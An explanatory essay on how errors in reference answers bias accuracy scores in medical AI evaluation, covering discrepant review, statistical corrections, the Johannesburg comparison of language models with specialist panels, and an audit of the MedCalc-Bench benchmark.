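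The general rule is short. Let $e$ be the share of reference answers that are wrong. Among those cases, let $c$ be the share where the system repeats the wrong answer and $g$ the share where it gives the right one. Then

$$\text{score}-\text{true accuracy}=e\,(c-g).$$

When a reference answer is wrong, a system loses credit for giving the right answer and gains credit for repeating the error. Its score therefore falls if it gives the right answer to these questions more often than it repeats the error, and rises if it repeats the error more often. The ranking of two systems reverses when these changes favor the weaker system by more than the stronger one's true lead. In the example, the perfect system loses 15 points and the other gains at least nine, a combined shift of at least 24 points against a true lead of 14.

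*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) simulates an extreme case, in which a classifier is no more accurate than a coin toss and the reference answers are wrong in 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also gets wrong. The classifier agrees with the reference answers in the 50% of cases it gets right and in the 30% where it gives the same wrong answer, so it scores 80%.

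Real systems can learn such errors in training. If the training labels and the test's reference answers come from the same source, a system may learn to repeat that source's errors and then be marked correct for them. The same can happen if the labels and answers are both based on the same image or ward notes.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, looked for this effect in 50 knee X-rays from a public repository. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to say whether each knee had osteoarthritis, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI model trained on the repository's labels. Measured against those same labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without help to 65.3% with it. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing the labels, and rated 23 of the 50 as "doubtful" on the grading scale.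 On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could be due to chance.

Dropping 23 images makes any gain harder to detect, but the gain also fell short of statistical significance when the team kept all 50, whether it counted the doubtful knees as all healthy or all arthritic. It is unclear which reference is better. Before discussion, the three graders' kappa on the yes-or-no question was only 0.38, and their grades were higher on average than the repository's, so they may simply have had a lower threshold for calling a knee arthritic. Baltay and colleagues describe the panel's grades as a competing reference and don't claim to have shown that they are better.

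### Reviewing only the disagreements

Discrepant review saves work because researchers recheck only the cases where the AI system and the reference answer differ, but it misses the errors they share. In the 100-case example, researchers would recheck five cases, two where the system was wrong and three where the reference answer was wrong. If the system was right about all three, its score would rise from 95% to 98%. The 12 shared errors would stay in the dataset, and the system's true accuracy would still be 86%.

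The FDA advises against using results revised in this way, even if the second check is a reference standard. By checking only the disagreements, researchers can learn whether the system or the original reference answer is right more often, but not how accurate either one is. To estimate accuracy, they must also check at least some of the agreements.

Hawkins and colleagues work through an invented example with 3,000 samples and a perfect second test. The new test and the old reference agree on 1,800 positives and 400 negatives. In another 600 samples only the new test is positive, and in 200 only the reference is. They run the perfect test on 200 samples from each of these four groups and weight the results by group size. The table gives their sensitivity figures and adds other figures calculated from the same counts.

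| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference answers | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| After reviewing only the disagreements | 98.6% | 61.3% |
| After also sampling the agreements | 95.6% | 53.1% |

Discrepant review gives scores that are too high on both measures because 5% of the agreed positives and 15% of the agreed negatives were wrong. Its scores are still closer to the truth than the original ones. More generally, Hawkins and colleagues point out that the original scores are often too low, so either set may be closer to the truth. Researchers can't tell which unless they check some of the agreed cases.

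#### Stomach biopsies in Wales

Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026) used discrepant review throughout *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, a study of cancer detection. They ran a commercial AI system on 848 stomach biopsies from three Welsh health boards, which pathologists had already reported on without the system's help. When the system agreed with the report, the report's diagnosis became the reference answer. When they differed, at least two expert pathologists who knew what the system had found discussed the case and ordered extra stains if necessary.

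The review confirmed eight lesions that the system had flagged and the original reports had missed. One was a cancer in a patient whose report described a benign ulcer, and a stain for cancer cells supported the new diagnosis. The other seven were small areas of intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that can precede cancer.

Judged against the reviewed answers, the system found all 40 cancers and 93 of 98 cases of metaplasia. If the seven additions were the only changes to the metaplasia answers, the review raised sensitivity for metaplasia only from 94.5% to 94.9% and specificity from 97.6% to 98.5%. The share of the system's metaplasia alerts that were correct rose more, from 83% to 89%.

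The unchecked agreements are a bigger source of doubt. In 785 cases, neither the original report nor the system found cancer, and nobody looked again. If two of those patients had cancer, the sensitivity for cancer would be 95%, not 100%. For metaplasia, the number of cases that both missed can be roughly estimated. The system found 86 of the 91 cases in the original reports, plus seven that the pathologists had missed. If it was equally good at finding the cases that the pathologists missed, then probably fewer than one case escaped both. But a tiny patch of metaplasia is probably hard for both to find, so the true number could be higher. If ten cases had escaped both, the sensitivity would be 86%.

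Several of the paper's authors work for Ibex, which makes the system, but the bias comes from the design and would be there even if every author were independent.

#### Medical histories in Seville

*The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records* (Wals Zurita, Miras del Rio and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with GPT-4 at picking out conditions such as diabetes from written medical histories. Five doctors in a radiation oncology department each read 50 histories, and GPT-4 read all 250. Where the doctors and GPT-4 disagreed, one senior physician decided who was right. GPT-4 found 96.8% of the conditions that counted as present, and the doctors found 88.8%.

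The physician who settled disagreements between GPT-4 and the other doctors in the test had also checked GPT-4's answers while the team developed its instructions. The team revised the instructions on a separate set of 50 histories until GPT-4 did at least as well as his own manual reading. The test therefore used instructions fitted to his judgment.

Kidney disease shows how much this could matter. The doctors were given no definition of it, and some didn't count kidney stones, whereas GPT-4 usually did, and so did the senior physician. The doctors missed 24 of the 39 cases, and GPT-4 missed one. Without this category, the doctors' figure rises to 92.5% while GPT-4's stays at 96.8%, so nearly half of the gap comes from one item on which both readings were arguably defensible. The rest is harder to attribute to differing definitions, since the doctors often overlooked conditions that the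 text stated outright.

The senior physician also reread the whole set several times, which is better than rereading only the disagreements. But he paid particular attention to the disagreements, and he alone later judged how many mistakes his reference answers contained, finding three.

#### The case for it, and a remedy

The best argument for discrepant review is patient safety. Once a system has flagged a possible cancer in a real patient, someone has to look again, whatever the effect on the statistics. Discrepant review also saves time. Reviewing all 848 Welsh biopsies would have taken the pathologists far longer, and a shortage of pathologists was one reason for trying the system.

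Neither argument requires researchers to recalculate the score. They can correct the patient's diagnosis, describe the correction and still publish the original counts. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) does this for a test that detects germs in joint fluid. But the older practice of recalculating scores continues. For *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026), a laboratory retested stored samples only where two tests for respiratory viruses disagreed, then rescored both tests against the result given by two of the three methods. Where the first two tests agreed, their result was accepted without a third test.

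To estimate accuracy, researchers should also re-review a random sample of the agreements, ideally mixed in with the disagreements so that reviewers can't tell which is which. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, 800 extra tests estimated sensitivity as precisely as about 1,450 tests on samples picked without regard to the earlier results.

But the sample can't be very small. If reviewers rechecked 100 of the 733 Welsh biopsies where neither the report nor the system found metaplasia, and all 100 were clear, the true rate of missed lesions could still be as high as about 3%, or some 22 patients. With 300 clear biopsies, it could be as high as about 1%. The sample also has to be random, because researchers can't apply the error rate from cases chosen for disagreement, as in Johannesburg, to cases where everyone agreed.

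### A different comparator, a different error rate

Scores can also change a great deal when researchers compare the same answers with a different reference. *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system* (Wharton, Ranger-Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pathologists diagnose as well from a scanned slide on a screen as from glass under a microscope. The study did not involve AI. Each pathologist read the same cases both ways, more than 30 days apart, and other pathologists judged whether each diagnosis differed from the hospital's original one in a way that would change the patient's care.

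| Comparison | Major disagreements |
|---|---|
| Screen reading against the original diagnosis | 8.00% |
| Microscope reading against the original diagnosis | 7.39% |
| Screen reading against microscope reading | 4.77% |
| Screen reading, with the original diagnosis used only to settle differences between the two readings | 2.97% |

Wharton and colleagues attribute the high rates in the first two rows partly to the length of the original diagnoses. Because of staff shortages during the pandemic, nobody had condensed them, and some ran to thousands of characters. Major disagreements were more common for the longer diagnoses (9.60%) than for the shorter ones (5.48%). The cases with longer diagnoses were also slightly harder. Cases classed as difficult made up 14.2% of the readings in the longer group and 12.5% in the shorter group, and pathologists tended to take a little longer over cases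 in the longer group. But the link between length and disagreement was unchanged when the team allowed for the difficult cases, so some of the 8.00% is probably a grading problem.

The lower figures also have weaknesses. The direct comparison missed any mistake a pathologist made twice, because the two readings agreed. The last row is a form of discrepant review, since the original diagnosis was used only for the 360 pairs of readings that differed. Two Roche employees also did the new comparisons, whereas the original team had 20 judges, mostly from outside the company. The 4.77% is a useful measure of how often a diagnosis changes between screen and microscope, but a poor guide to how often either diagnosis is wrong.

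### Correcting the score by calculation

If the reference standard's error rates are known, researchers can rearrange the formulas for apparent sensitivity and specificity to correct a test's results. Sherwin gives an invented example with 110 patients, in which a test appears to have a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80%. If the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the test's corrected figures are 91% and 86%.

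The answer depends heavily on those assumed error rates. With 75% and 90% instead, Sherwin's corrected figures are 85% and 100%. Worked out exactly, the last figure is 101.5%, which is impossible, so the assumptions don't fit the counts. Researchers rarely get such a clear warning, because wrong assumptions usually produce a plausible number.

*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (2012) proposes a correction for cases where the test and the reference both rely on fallible expert readings. The correction uses kappa to measure how unreliable the readings are. But kappa rises when experts make the same mistakes, so a correction based on it could be too small in those cases.

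#### Combining several tests

A composite reference standard is meant to improve the reference answers. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (2015) recommends one for typhoid, and also shows the risk of using one through an invented example. In the example, 20% of the patients have typhoid, and the new test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Existing test A misses half the cases but never gives a false positive. Existing test B is right for 85% of patients with typhoid and 85% of those without. The composite counts a patient as having typhoid if either A or B is positive.

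| | New test's apparent sensitivity against A | Against the composite |
|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated | 80.0% | 52.5% |
| New test tends to miss the same patients as A | 96.0% | 53.2% |

The composite almost removes the effect of the errors the new test shares with A, but B's false positives lower the new test's measured sensitivity far below the true 80%. Requiring both A and B to be positive would bring it back to 80% when the errors are unrelated, but the new test's measured specificity would then be 81% because the composite would miss most of the real cases. The rule for combining A and B should therefore depend on which kind of error they make.

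#### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis does without a reference answer. It treats each patient's true condition as unknown and looks for the prevalence and error rates that best explain the pattern of results across several tests. With three tests, for example, the expected share of patients who are positive on the first two and negative on the third is

$$p\,Se_1\,Se_2\,(1-Se_3)+(1-p)(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)\,Sp_3 .$$

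There are eight such patterns, and their shares must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Three tests are therefore just enough to calculate everything. (Two tests on a single group of patients supply three numbers for five unknowns.)

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the tests err independently among patients with the same true condition. With three tests, no information is left over to check this assumption. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well but give very different sensitivities and specificities, and it recommends reporting results under a range of assumptions.

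#### The Dawid and Skene model

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a version for human raters in 1979. It allows more than two possible answers and estimates a separate set of error rates for each doctor, so it can give a careful doctor more weight than a careless one. The usual calculation goes as follows:

1. Give each patient a starting probability for each diagnosis, such as the share of doctors who chose it.
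2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct. Use them to estimate how common each diagnosis $j$ is, written $p_j$, and how often doctor $k$ answers $l$ when the true diagnosis is $j$, written $\pi^{(k)}_{jl}$.
3. Recalculate each patient's probabilities from those estimates. If doctor $k$ gave patient $i$ the answer $x_{ik}$, the probability of diagnosis $j$ is proportional to

$$p_j\prod_k \pi^{(k)}_{j\,x_{ik}} .$$

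4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the estimates settle at 95% accuracy for one doctor and 70% for each of the other two, and half the patients have heart failure. The first doctor diagnoses heart failure in the breathless woman and the other two don't. A majority vote would go against heart failure, but the model gives odds of $\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\left(\frac{0.30}{0.70}\right)^2\approx 3.5$ in favour of it, a probability of 78%.

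The product in step 3 depends on the same independence assumption, and the model's estimates can be badly wrong if that assumption fails. If the two weaker doctors trained together and always give the same answer, right or wrong, the model fits the data best by treating both as always right. It then estimates the best doctor's accuracy at 68%, because that doctor agrees with them on 68% of patients (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30). Adding an AI system as another rater can cause the same error if it learned from those doctors' labels, since the model would treat its agreement with them as independent confirmation.

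Some published datasets already contain labels made this way, including NuCLS, a collection of breast cancer slides in which several pathologists marked the cell nuclei. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, points out that a model inferred the labels from those markings and that nobody has verified them independently. Olayinka instead estimated how often one fixed AI system would agree with a new pathologist similar to the five in the data. The system's raw agreement with those five was 54.7%. The estimate ranged from 42.0% to 64.6% depending on the assumptions, including how closely the system's answers were linked to the pathologists'.

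## What happened when senior doctors re-examined a hospital's diagnoses?

In the VALID study by Bassett and colleagues, pairs of specialists re-diagnosed 300 inpatients of a large public hospital in Johannesburg and rejected many of the ward diagnoses. The most senior doctors available then re-diagnosed 20 of those cases. Their answers were closer to those of most AI models than to those of the specialists.

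### How the panels worked

The team began with 539 complete inpatient cases, each with clinical notes, laboratory results, vital signs, scans and radiologists' reports. Abstractors assembled the records into case files, which the team proofread. The panels and the AI models both relied on these files, so if an abstractor left out a blood result, both would miss it, and a ward doctor who had acted on that result would look wrong.

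The panels reviewed 300 of the 539 cases. The team picked 139 of them broadly at random (the balanced group) and the other 161 because the AI models' answers clashed with the ward diagnosis (the discordant group). To find the discordant cases, the team had AI judges score the models' answers as if the ward diagnosis were correct, then took cases in which every model's answer seemed to endanger the patient. In these cases, either the models' answers or the ward diagnosis was probably badly wrong.

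Each panel had two doctors from the relevant specialty. They read the file separately, then agreed on a primary diagnosis, a secondary diagnosis, a differential diagnosis for the time of admission and the reasoning behind them. Next, they said whether they agreed with the ward diagnosis, and then they graded one AI model's answer to the case. Although the doctors made their own diagnoses first, the clinical notes may have revealed the ward's opinion, as in the Boston study.

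In one case, the panel diagnosed acute hepatitis B in a patient with HIV, based on the sudden onset, an enlarged liver, blood tests typical of a recent infection and an ultrasound with no sign of long-standing disease. The AI model produced the same diagnosis from much the same evidence, and its output also included restarting HIV treatment as a possible trigger for the flare. The panel rated the model's reasoning 5 out of 5.

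### How often the panels rejected the ward diagnosis

The panels agreed with the ward diagnosis in 163 cases and disagreed in 137 (46%). These figures come from a companion paper, *Can LLMs Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026). The main paper doesn't report how often the panels agreed with the ward.

That rate is far above the 7% to 30% found in most studies of diagnostic error, mainly because more than half of the cases were included on suspicion of error. The rate for ordinary admissions at this hospital must be lower, but we can't calculate how much lower from the combined count. For example, the panels could have rejected 60% of the ward diagnoses in the discordant group and about 29% in the balanced group, or 50% and about 41%.

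A rejected diagnosis is also not necessarily an error, because two specialists with a finished file and time to think may prefer a different diagnosis even when the ward's was defensible. Still, the panel's verdicts seem to reflect real differences between the diagnoses. The AI judges later compared each ward diagnosis with the panel's, with no indication of whether the panel had agreed with the ward. Rouillard and colleagues found that the judges' safety scores tended to be lower where the panel had disagreed.

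### Scores against the panels' answers

The team then tested ten AI models from late 2025, since superseded, against the panels' answers. Scoring them on four measures in 300 cases required about 12,000 judgments, too many for the panels, so three AI judges scored the answers instead. The judges received the model's answer and the panel's reference answer but not the case file.

The main score runs from 1 to 5, with 40% of the weight on the diagnosis, 20% on the differential diagnosis and 40% on patient safety. The safety part rates how safe the patient would be if doctors acted on the answer and the panel was right. A safety score of 1 means critical harm is likely, and a 2 means major harm is probable.

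| | All cases | Balanced group | Discordant group | Share scoring below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, the best model | 3.35 | 3.43 | 3.28 | 10% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, the weakest model | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.71 | 18% |
| Ward diagnosis | 2.50 | 2.63 | 2.39 | 22% |

The last column of the paper's table shows low patient safety scores according to the text, but low combined scores according to the caption. The ward had the largest share of low scores on either reading. In case-by-case comparisons, GPT-5.1 beat the ward at least 79% of the time, and every model beat it at least 62% of the time.

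The way the team chose the discordant cases doesn't explain the models' lead, because the lead was almost as large in the balanced group. The ten models averaged 3.20 in the balanced group, 0.57 above the ward, and 3.01 in the discordant group, 0.62 above the ward. Skipped cases also made little difference. The two Claude models answered only about 65% of the cases because they accepted at most 100 images at a time, and the team didn't count the missing answers against them. On the 195 cases that every model answered, GPT-5.1 still led the ward, 3.32 to 2.50.

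GPT-5.1 still leads the ward by 3.43 to 2.63 when we leave out the differential diagnosis and average the other two parts. This addresses a more reasonable complaint, that busy ward doctors rarely write out a full differential. The ward scored only 1.99 on that part.

The absolute scores should be treated with more caution than the ranking, because the AI judges graded about a point more harshly than the human panels did. When the team rescaled the judges' scores to match human grading, the ward's score rose to 3.57 and GPT-5.1's to 4.01, which halved the gap between them. On the new scale, under 3% of answers from the ward and from each model fell below the danger line of 2.5, so it would be wrong to conclude that 22% of this hospital's diagnoses put patients in serious danger.

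The comparison is also uneven. The models and the panels had the assembled file, while the ward doctors had a crowded public ward, incomplete information and little time for paperwork. But the ward doctors had also met the patients. If a doctor based a diagnosis on something she saw at the bedside and never wrote down, neither the panel nor the models had that evidence, so she got no credit for it. Bassett and colleagues say the result doesn't imply that the clinicians did poor work. It measures the quality of the recorded diagnosis, which is what matters to anyone who wants to use ward diagnoses as reference answers.

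### Twenty cases decided again

To check the panels, the team looked for cases in which nearly all the models had scored badly against the panel's answer. It gave 20 of these to tie-breaker panels of its most senior physicians. Their diagnoses became the new reference answers, and the AI judges scored all the other diagnoses against them, including those of the first panels.

| | Mean score | Probability of a higher true score than the first panels |
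|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.29 | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.22 | 97.4% |
| o3 | 3.09 | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.03 | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 87.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.96 | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.95 | 86.4% |
| o4-mini | 2.79 | 74.3% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.60 | 45.6% |
| First panels | 2.57 | |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.48 | 39.8% |
| Ward diagnosis | 2.25 | 15.0% |

Nine of the ten models had a higher mean than the first panels, though Claude 4.1 Opus was ahead by only 0.03. A caption in the paper gives the number as seven, but the table shows nine. The paper concludes that the panels may have been wrong in many of the cases where the models were thought to have failed, and that in the most disputed cases the best models may have been closer to the truth than the specialists who graded them.

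The first panels didn't clearly improve on the ward in these cases either. They scored 0.32 higher, but there is an estimated 15% chance that the ward was actually better.

### The unreadable radiology reports

While analysing the 20 cases, the team found that the models had mistakenly received the radiologists' written reports as images of 128 by 128 pixels, far too small for a person to read. The models had the scans themselves at normal quality, so they could still produce plausible answers, which may be why nobody had noticed the mistake.

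The team ran all the cases again with readable reports, and the results above come from that second run. For seven models, the paper compares the two runs on a version of the score that also counts reasoning:

| | Unreadable reports | Readable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.90 | 3.28 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.05 | 3.26 |
| o3 | 3.10 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.82 | 2.98 |
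| o4-mini | 2.78 | 2.92 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.91 | 2.90 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from fifth of the seven models to first. A hospital using the ranking based on the unreadable reports would have picked a different model, and improving the reference answers could not have corrected that. In a few trials with only the unreadable reports and no scans, models sometimes invented diagnoses.

One answer the panels graded may show the problem. A patient had collapsed with right-sided weakness and trouble speaking, and the panel diagnosed a stroke caused by a blocked artery, partly because the CT scan showed no bleeding. The AI model gave the same diagnosis, but it wrote that the CT images "would help rule out haemorrhage" without reporting what they showed. The panel still gave the model's reasoning 5 out of 5. It isn't known whether this model had an unreadable report, and the sentence may just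 be badly worded. Either way, a grader who checks only whether the diagnosis is right and the argument sounds sensible can miss that a model never used a decisive result.

Doctors are well placed to catch such errors when they ask why every model failed on the same patient. Catching them before the test would take less work, and someone could do it by opening a few of the exact files the models will receive and trying to read them.

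### Did the models really beat the specialists?

The argument for the models has several weaknesses, starting with how the team picked the 20 cases. If a panel gets a diagnosis wrong and all the models get it right, the models all score badly because they are marked against the panel's answer. The lowest-scoring cases will therefore include a large share of the panels' worst mistakes, however accurate the panels were overall.

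Suppose the first panels were wrong in only 15 of the 300 cases, and the models were right in all 15. Suppose also that in five other cases, the panels were right and every model was wrong. These 20 cases would have the lowest scores, and the senior doctors would agree with the models in 15 of them. Yet the panels would have been right in 95% of the 300 cases. A model that missed the five cases and 30 others, each of which some other models got right, would have been right in 88%.

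The senior doctors received no cases on which the panel and the models agreed, so the review has a bias close to that of discrepant review. Bassett and colleagues acknowledge that the result is only indicative because they did not choose the cases at random.

The team discovered the input error while analysing the 20 cases, so it must have selected them using answers from models that couldn't read the radiology reports. Some cases may have qualified because the key finding was in one of those reports. The models could easily improve on these cases in the second run, once they could read the reports, but the first panels had no second attempt.

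Another problem is that the senior doctors saw both the first panel's answer and the models' answers. Seniority only partly protects against a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

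In Johannesburg, by contrast, the senior doctors saw two conflicting answers. One may offset the other, and it is hard to say which would influence the doctors more. A model's answer could be more persuasive because it is fluent and confident. The review describes this effect as plausible but reports no direct test of it. Several models giving similar answers might also look like a majority. A doctor who sees two diagnoses may also choose between them when a third is correct. The published scores can't show how far the senior doctors followed the models, because the doctors presumably saw answers from the faulty first run, and the scores are for the second.

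Twenty cases also leave a lot of room for chance, more than the paper's table suggests. It gives 95% confidence intervals of 3.01 to 3.61 for GPT-5.1 and 2.33 to 2.79 for the first panels. These don't overlap, which would make GPT-5.1's lead all but certain. But they don't fit the 97.6% probability in the same table. They do fit it if they are really 68% intervals, the kind used in the paper's chart of the same results. Half the width of each interval is then one standard error, and the gap is

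$$\frac{3.29-2.57}{\sqrt{0.30^2+0.23^2}}\approx 1.9$$

standard errors, which corresponds to a probability of about 97%. The same sum comes close to the paper's probabilities for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Mini and the ward. True 95% intervals would run from about 2.7 to 3.9 for GPT-5.1 and from 2.1 to 3.0 for the panels. GPT-5.1 probably did better on these cases, but by an amount that could be anything from trivial to very large.

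Only two of the ten models passed the 95% mark. Nine came out ahead, but this is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because the models tend to do well and badly on the same patients. The correlation between two models' scores across the 300 cases was typically around 0.59. If the senior doctors happened to favour answers the models shared in a few cases, most of the ten scores would have risen together.

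A later version of the work, an abstract submitted to a journal in August, replaces the list of models with a single comparison. In *Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) report that a "predefined" group of the top three models beat the first panels with 97% probability. One comparison fixed in advance is better than ten, but the April paper doesn't mention this group, so readers can't tell from it when the team chose the three models. The 20 cases and the way the team picked them are unchanged.

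The last weakness is the scoring. AI judges now graded the first panels' diagnoses in the same way as the models', but the team had compared the judges' grades with human grades on only 30 diagnoses written by people, all from the ward. A panel of two doctors may write a few words where a model writes a careful paragraph. If the judges favoured fuller answers, the models would gain where the comparison is closest. There is no evidence that the judges did this, but 30 ward diagnoses are too few to rule it out.

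#### What survives

The senior doctors' answers often differed greatly from those of the first panels. On a scale where 5 is a perfect match, the first panels averaged 2.57, and harsh scoring explains only part of the gap. So in the hardest cases at this hospital, a different pair of specialists might well have produced a different reference answer. If the senior doctors were right, the study had also marked some correct AI answers as dangerous mistakes.

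Correcting those cases would barely change the main results. Even if GPT-5.1 had scored the minimum of 1 on all 20 cases against the first panels, replacing those scores with its 3.29 would raise its overall average by about 0.16, from 3.35 to 3.51. The ward would probably still rank last, since it came last against both sets of reference answers and in both groups of cases.

These 20 cases can't establish that the models diagnose better than specialist panels. The models may be better, but a panel that is better overall could easily lose on cases selected this way.

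### A comparison that would settle it

The balanced group is a good place to start, because the team chose those 139 cases broadly at random and the first panels have already diagnosed them. A stronger study could run as follows:

1. Senior doctors who have not worked on the cases diagnose each patient from the full file. They don't see the first panel's answer or any AI answer, and someone removes the ward's conclusions from the notes as far as possible. Each doctor records a diagnosis before they discuss the case.
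2. A program puts the answers from the ward, the first panel and one AI model into the same format, with the same maximum number of diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues did this in Boston.
3. Other doctors, who set none of the diagnoses, grade the answers against the senior panel's without knowing who wrote them. They also guess the source of each answer, as the Boston graders did.
4. The team names the AI model and the main comparison before anyone sees a grade.

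The first panels used only the records of a single admission. Later evidence, such as a biopsy or a second admission, would help where it exists, because it could show that both the panels and the senior doctors were wrong. To limit hindsight bias, the senior doctors should see this evidence only after recording their diagnosis.

The 20 cases give a rough idea of the number needed. They imply that the difference between a model's score and a panel's score varies from case to case with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about

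$$\left(\frac{2.8\times1.7}{0.3}\right)^2\approx 250$$

cases. With the 139 balanced cases alone, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 points. Human graders might be more or less consistent than the AI judges, so a small pilot should come first.

The new study should keep the scans. The Boston results cover only reasoning from text, as the medical reference service epocrates notes, and the Johannesburg cases are valuable partly because they include images. Even with scans, the study would test second opinions based on a file, rather than real-time decisions or patient management. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, drew the same distinction about the Boston study in comments to the Science Media Centre.

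Senior review would cost less than one might expect. Bassett and colleagues report that their two-doctor panels cost about $40 per case, or some $12,000 for all 300. At that rate, a senior panel could review the 139 balanced cases for about $5,600 or 250 new ones for about $10,000. The new cases would also need a first panel, raising their total to about $20,000, and blinded grading would cost extra in either design. The team estimates that a panel would cost only $2 per case at Nigerian public-sector salaries. The AI models cost between about one cent and 50 cents per case, so a hospital could afford to run a model on every patient, but doctors' time would still limit how many of its answers they could check.

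## What errors have doctors found in published medical benchmarks?

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) rechecked the answers in MedCalc-Bench, a published benchmark that tests whether a language model can calculate the scores doctors use to judge a patient's condition or risk. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, they estimate that at least 27% of the benchmark's test answers are wrong or belong to questions that can't be answered.

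Each item gives a patient's story from a published case report and asks for one of 55 scores. One of these, LACE, predicts whether a patient will soon be readmitted to hospital. A patient might get 4 points for a four-day stay, 3 for an emergency admission, 2 for other illnesses and 2 for two recent emergency visits, for a total of 11. A model has to find the right facts in the text and apply the scoring rule. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer.

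GPT-3.5, an older language model, matched each story to a suitable score, GPT-4 picked out the relevant facts, and a short program for each score calculated the reference answer. Doctors did not work out these answers. The benchmark's creators then reviewed the 1,047 test items by hand but missed many errors.

### The three phases of the audit

In the first phase, an AI model with web search (Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked each story, the original answer and the facts behind it five times. The team flagged an answer only if at least four of the five checks found a clinically meaningful mistake. They flagged 279 answers (26.6%), spread over 40 of the 55 scores. A physician on the team then did a small sequential review of seven flagged answers he picked from his own field. He could see the AI's objection to each answer, and he agreed with it every time.

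In the second phase, the same model calculated every score from scratch. It was given only the story and the question, and it could answer "unknown". It again made five attempts, and the team generally accepted an answer if at least four agreed. This settled 887 of the 1,047 items. The new answer differed from the original by more than 5% in 220 of them and was "unknown" in another 66. These 286 items make up 27.3% of the whole test, assuming the original answers to the 160 unsettled items were right. Among the settled items alone, the rate is 32%.

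Ye and colleagues find it reassuring that the two phases gave such similar rates. The similarity is only mildly reassuring, because the same model did both jobs and could have misread a scoring rule the same way both times.

In the third phase, three physicians calculated the scores for 50 of the 286 suspect items, with one physician per item. The team chose the items where the original and recomputed answers differed most, because a physician's review was most likely to change something there. The physicians' scores matched the recomputed answers in 37 of the 50 cases (74%) and the original answers in 10 (20%). For small whole-number scores, the team counted a difference of one point as a match.

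The recomputed answers are better on these items, but they still differed from the physician's on about a quarter of them. The team therefore used the physicians' answers for the 50 items. Where a physician's answer exposed a systematic mistake by the AI, the team also corrected similar items that no physician had seen. The physicians may also have made mistakes, and because only one physician answered each item, there is no way to tell how often a second would have disagreed.

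### What was wrong with the answers

Some errors arose when GPT-4 took the wrong fact from the text. One question asked for a diabetic man's anion gap, a measure that rises when acid builds up in the blood, adjusted for his level of the protein albumin. His story doesn't give an albumin level. GPT-4 used his haemoglobin, 17.1 grams per decilitre, which would be about four times a normal albumin level and is physically impossible. The unadjusted gap is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate, or 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is dangerously high. The false albumin turned it into

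$$30+2.5\times(4-17.1)=-2.75.$$

A model that noticed the missing albumin and declined to answer would have lost the point.

Other errors came from the programs that did the calculations. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures how conscious a patient is by adding points for eye opening, speech and movement. The benchmark's program counted one of these values twice, which made the patient seem more alert than they were. Such a mistake can affect every item that uses the same program.

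In a third group, the question didn't suit the patient. One item asked for a woman's sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but her blood sugar was dangerously low, at 33 milligrams per decilitre. The formula still produced 139.392, which became the reference answer.

The physicians' comments also showed that some items have more than one defensible answer. Many stories cover weeks of illness without specifying which day to score. Scoring rules also change. Doctors compare the strength of opioids by converting each dose to an equivalent dose of morphine. Under older US guidance, they multiplied methadone doses above 60 milligrams a day by 12, but they now multiply them by 4.7. A patient on 80 milligrams a day would score 960 under the older rule and 376 under the current one.

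These errors made the tested models look worse than they were. Four leading models from February 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 settled items when graded against the original answers, and substantially higher when graded against the revised ones. Part of that improvement could come from tendencies they share with the model that recomputed most of the revised answers.

### Learning from wrong answers

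Developers also use reference answers to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 cases. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recomputed ones.

| | Trained on original answers | Trained on recomputed answers |
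|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, scored against the physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases, scored against the recomputed answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

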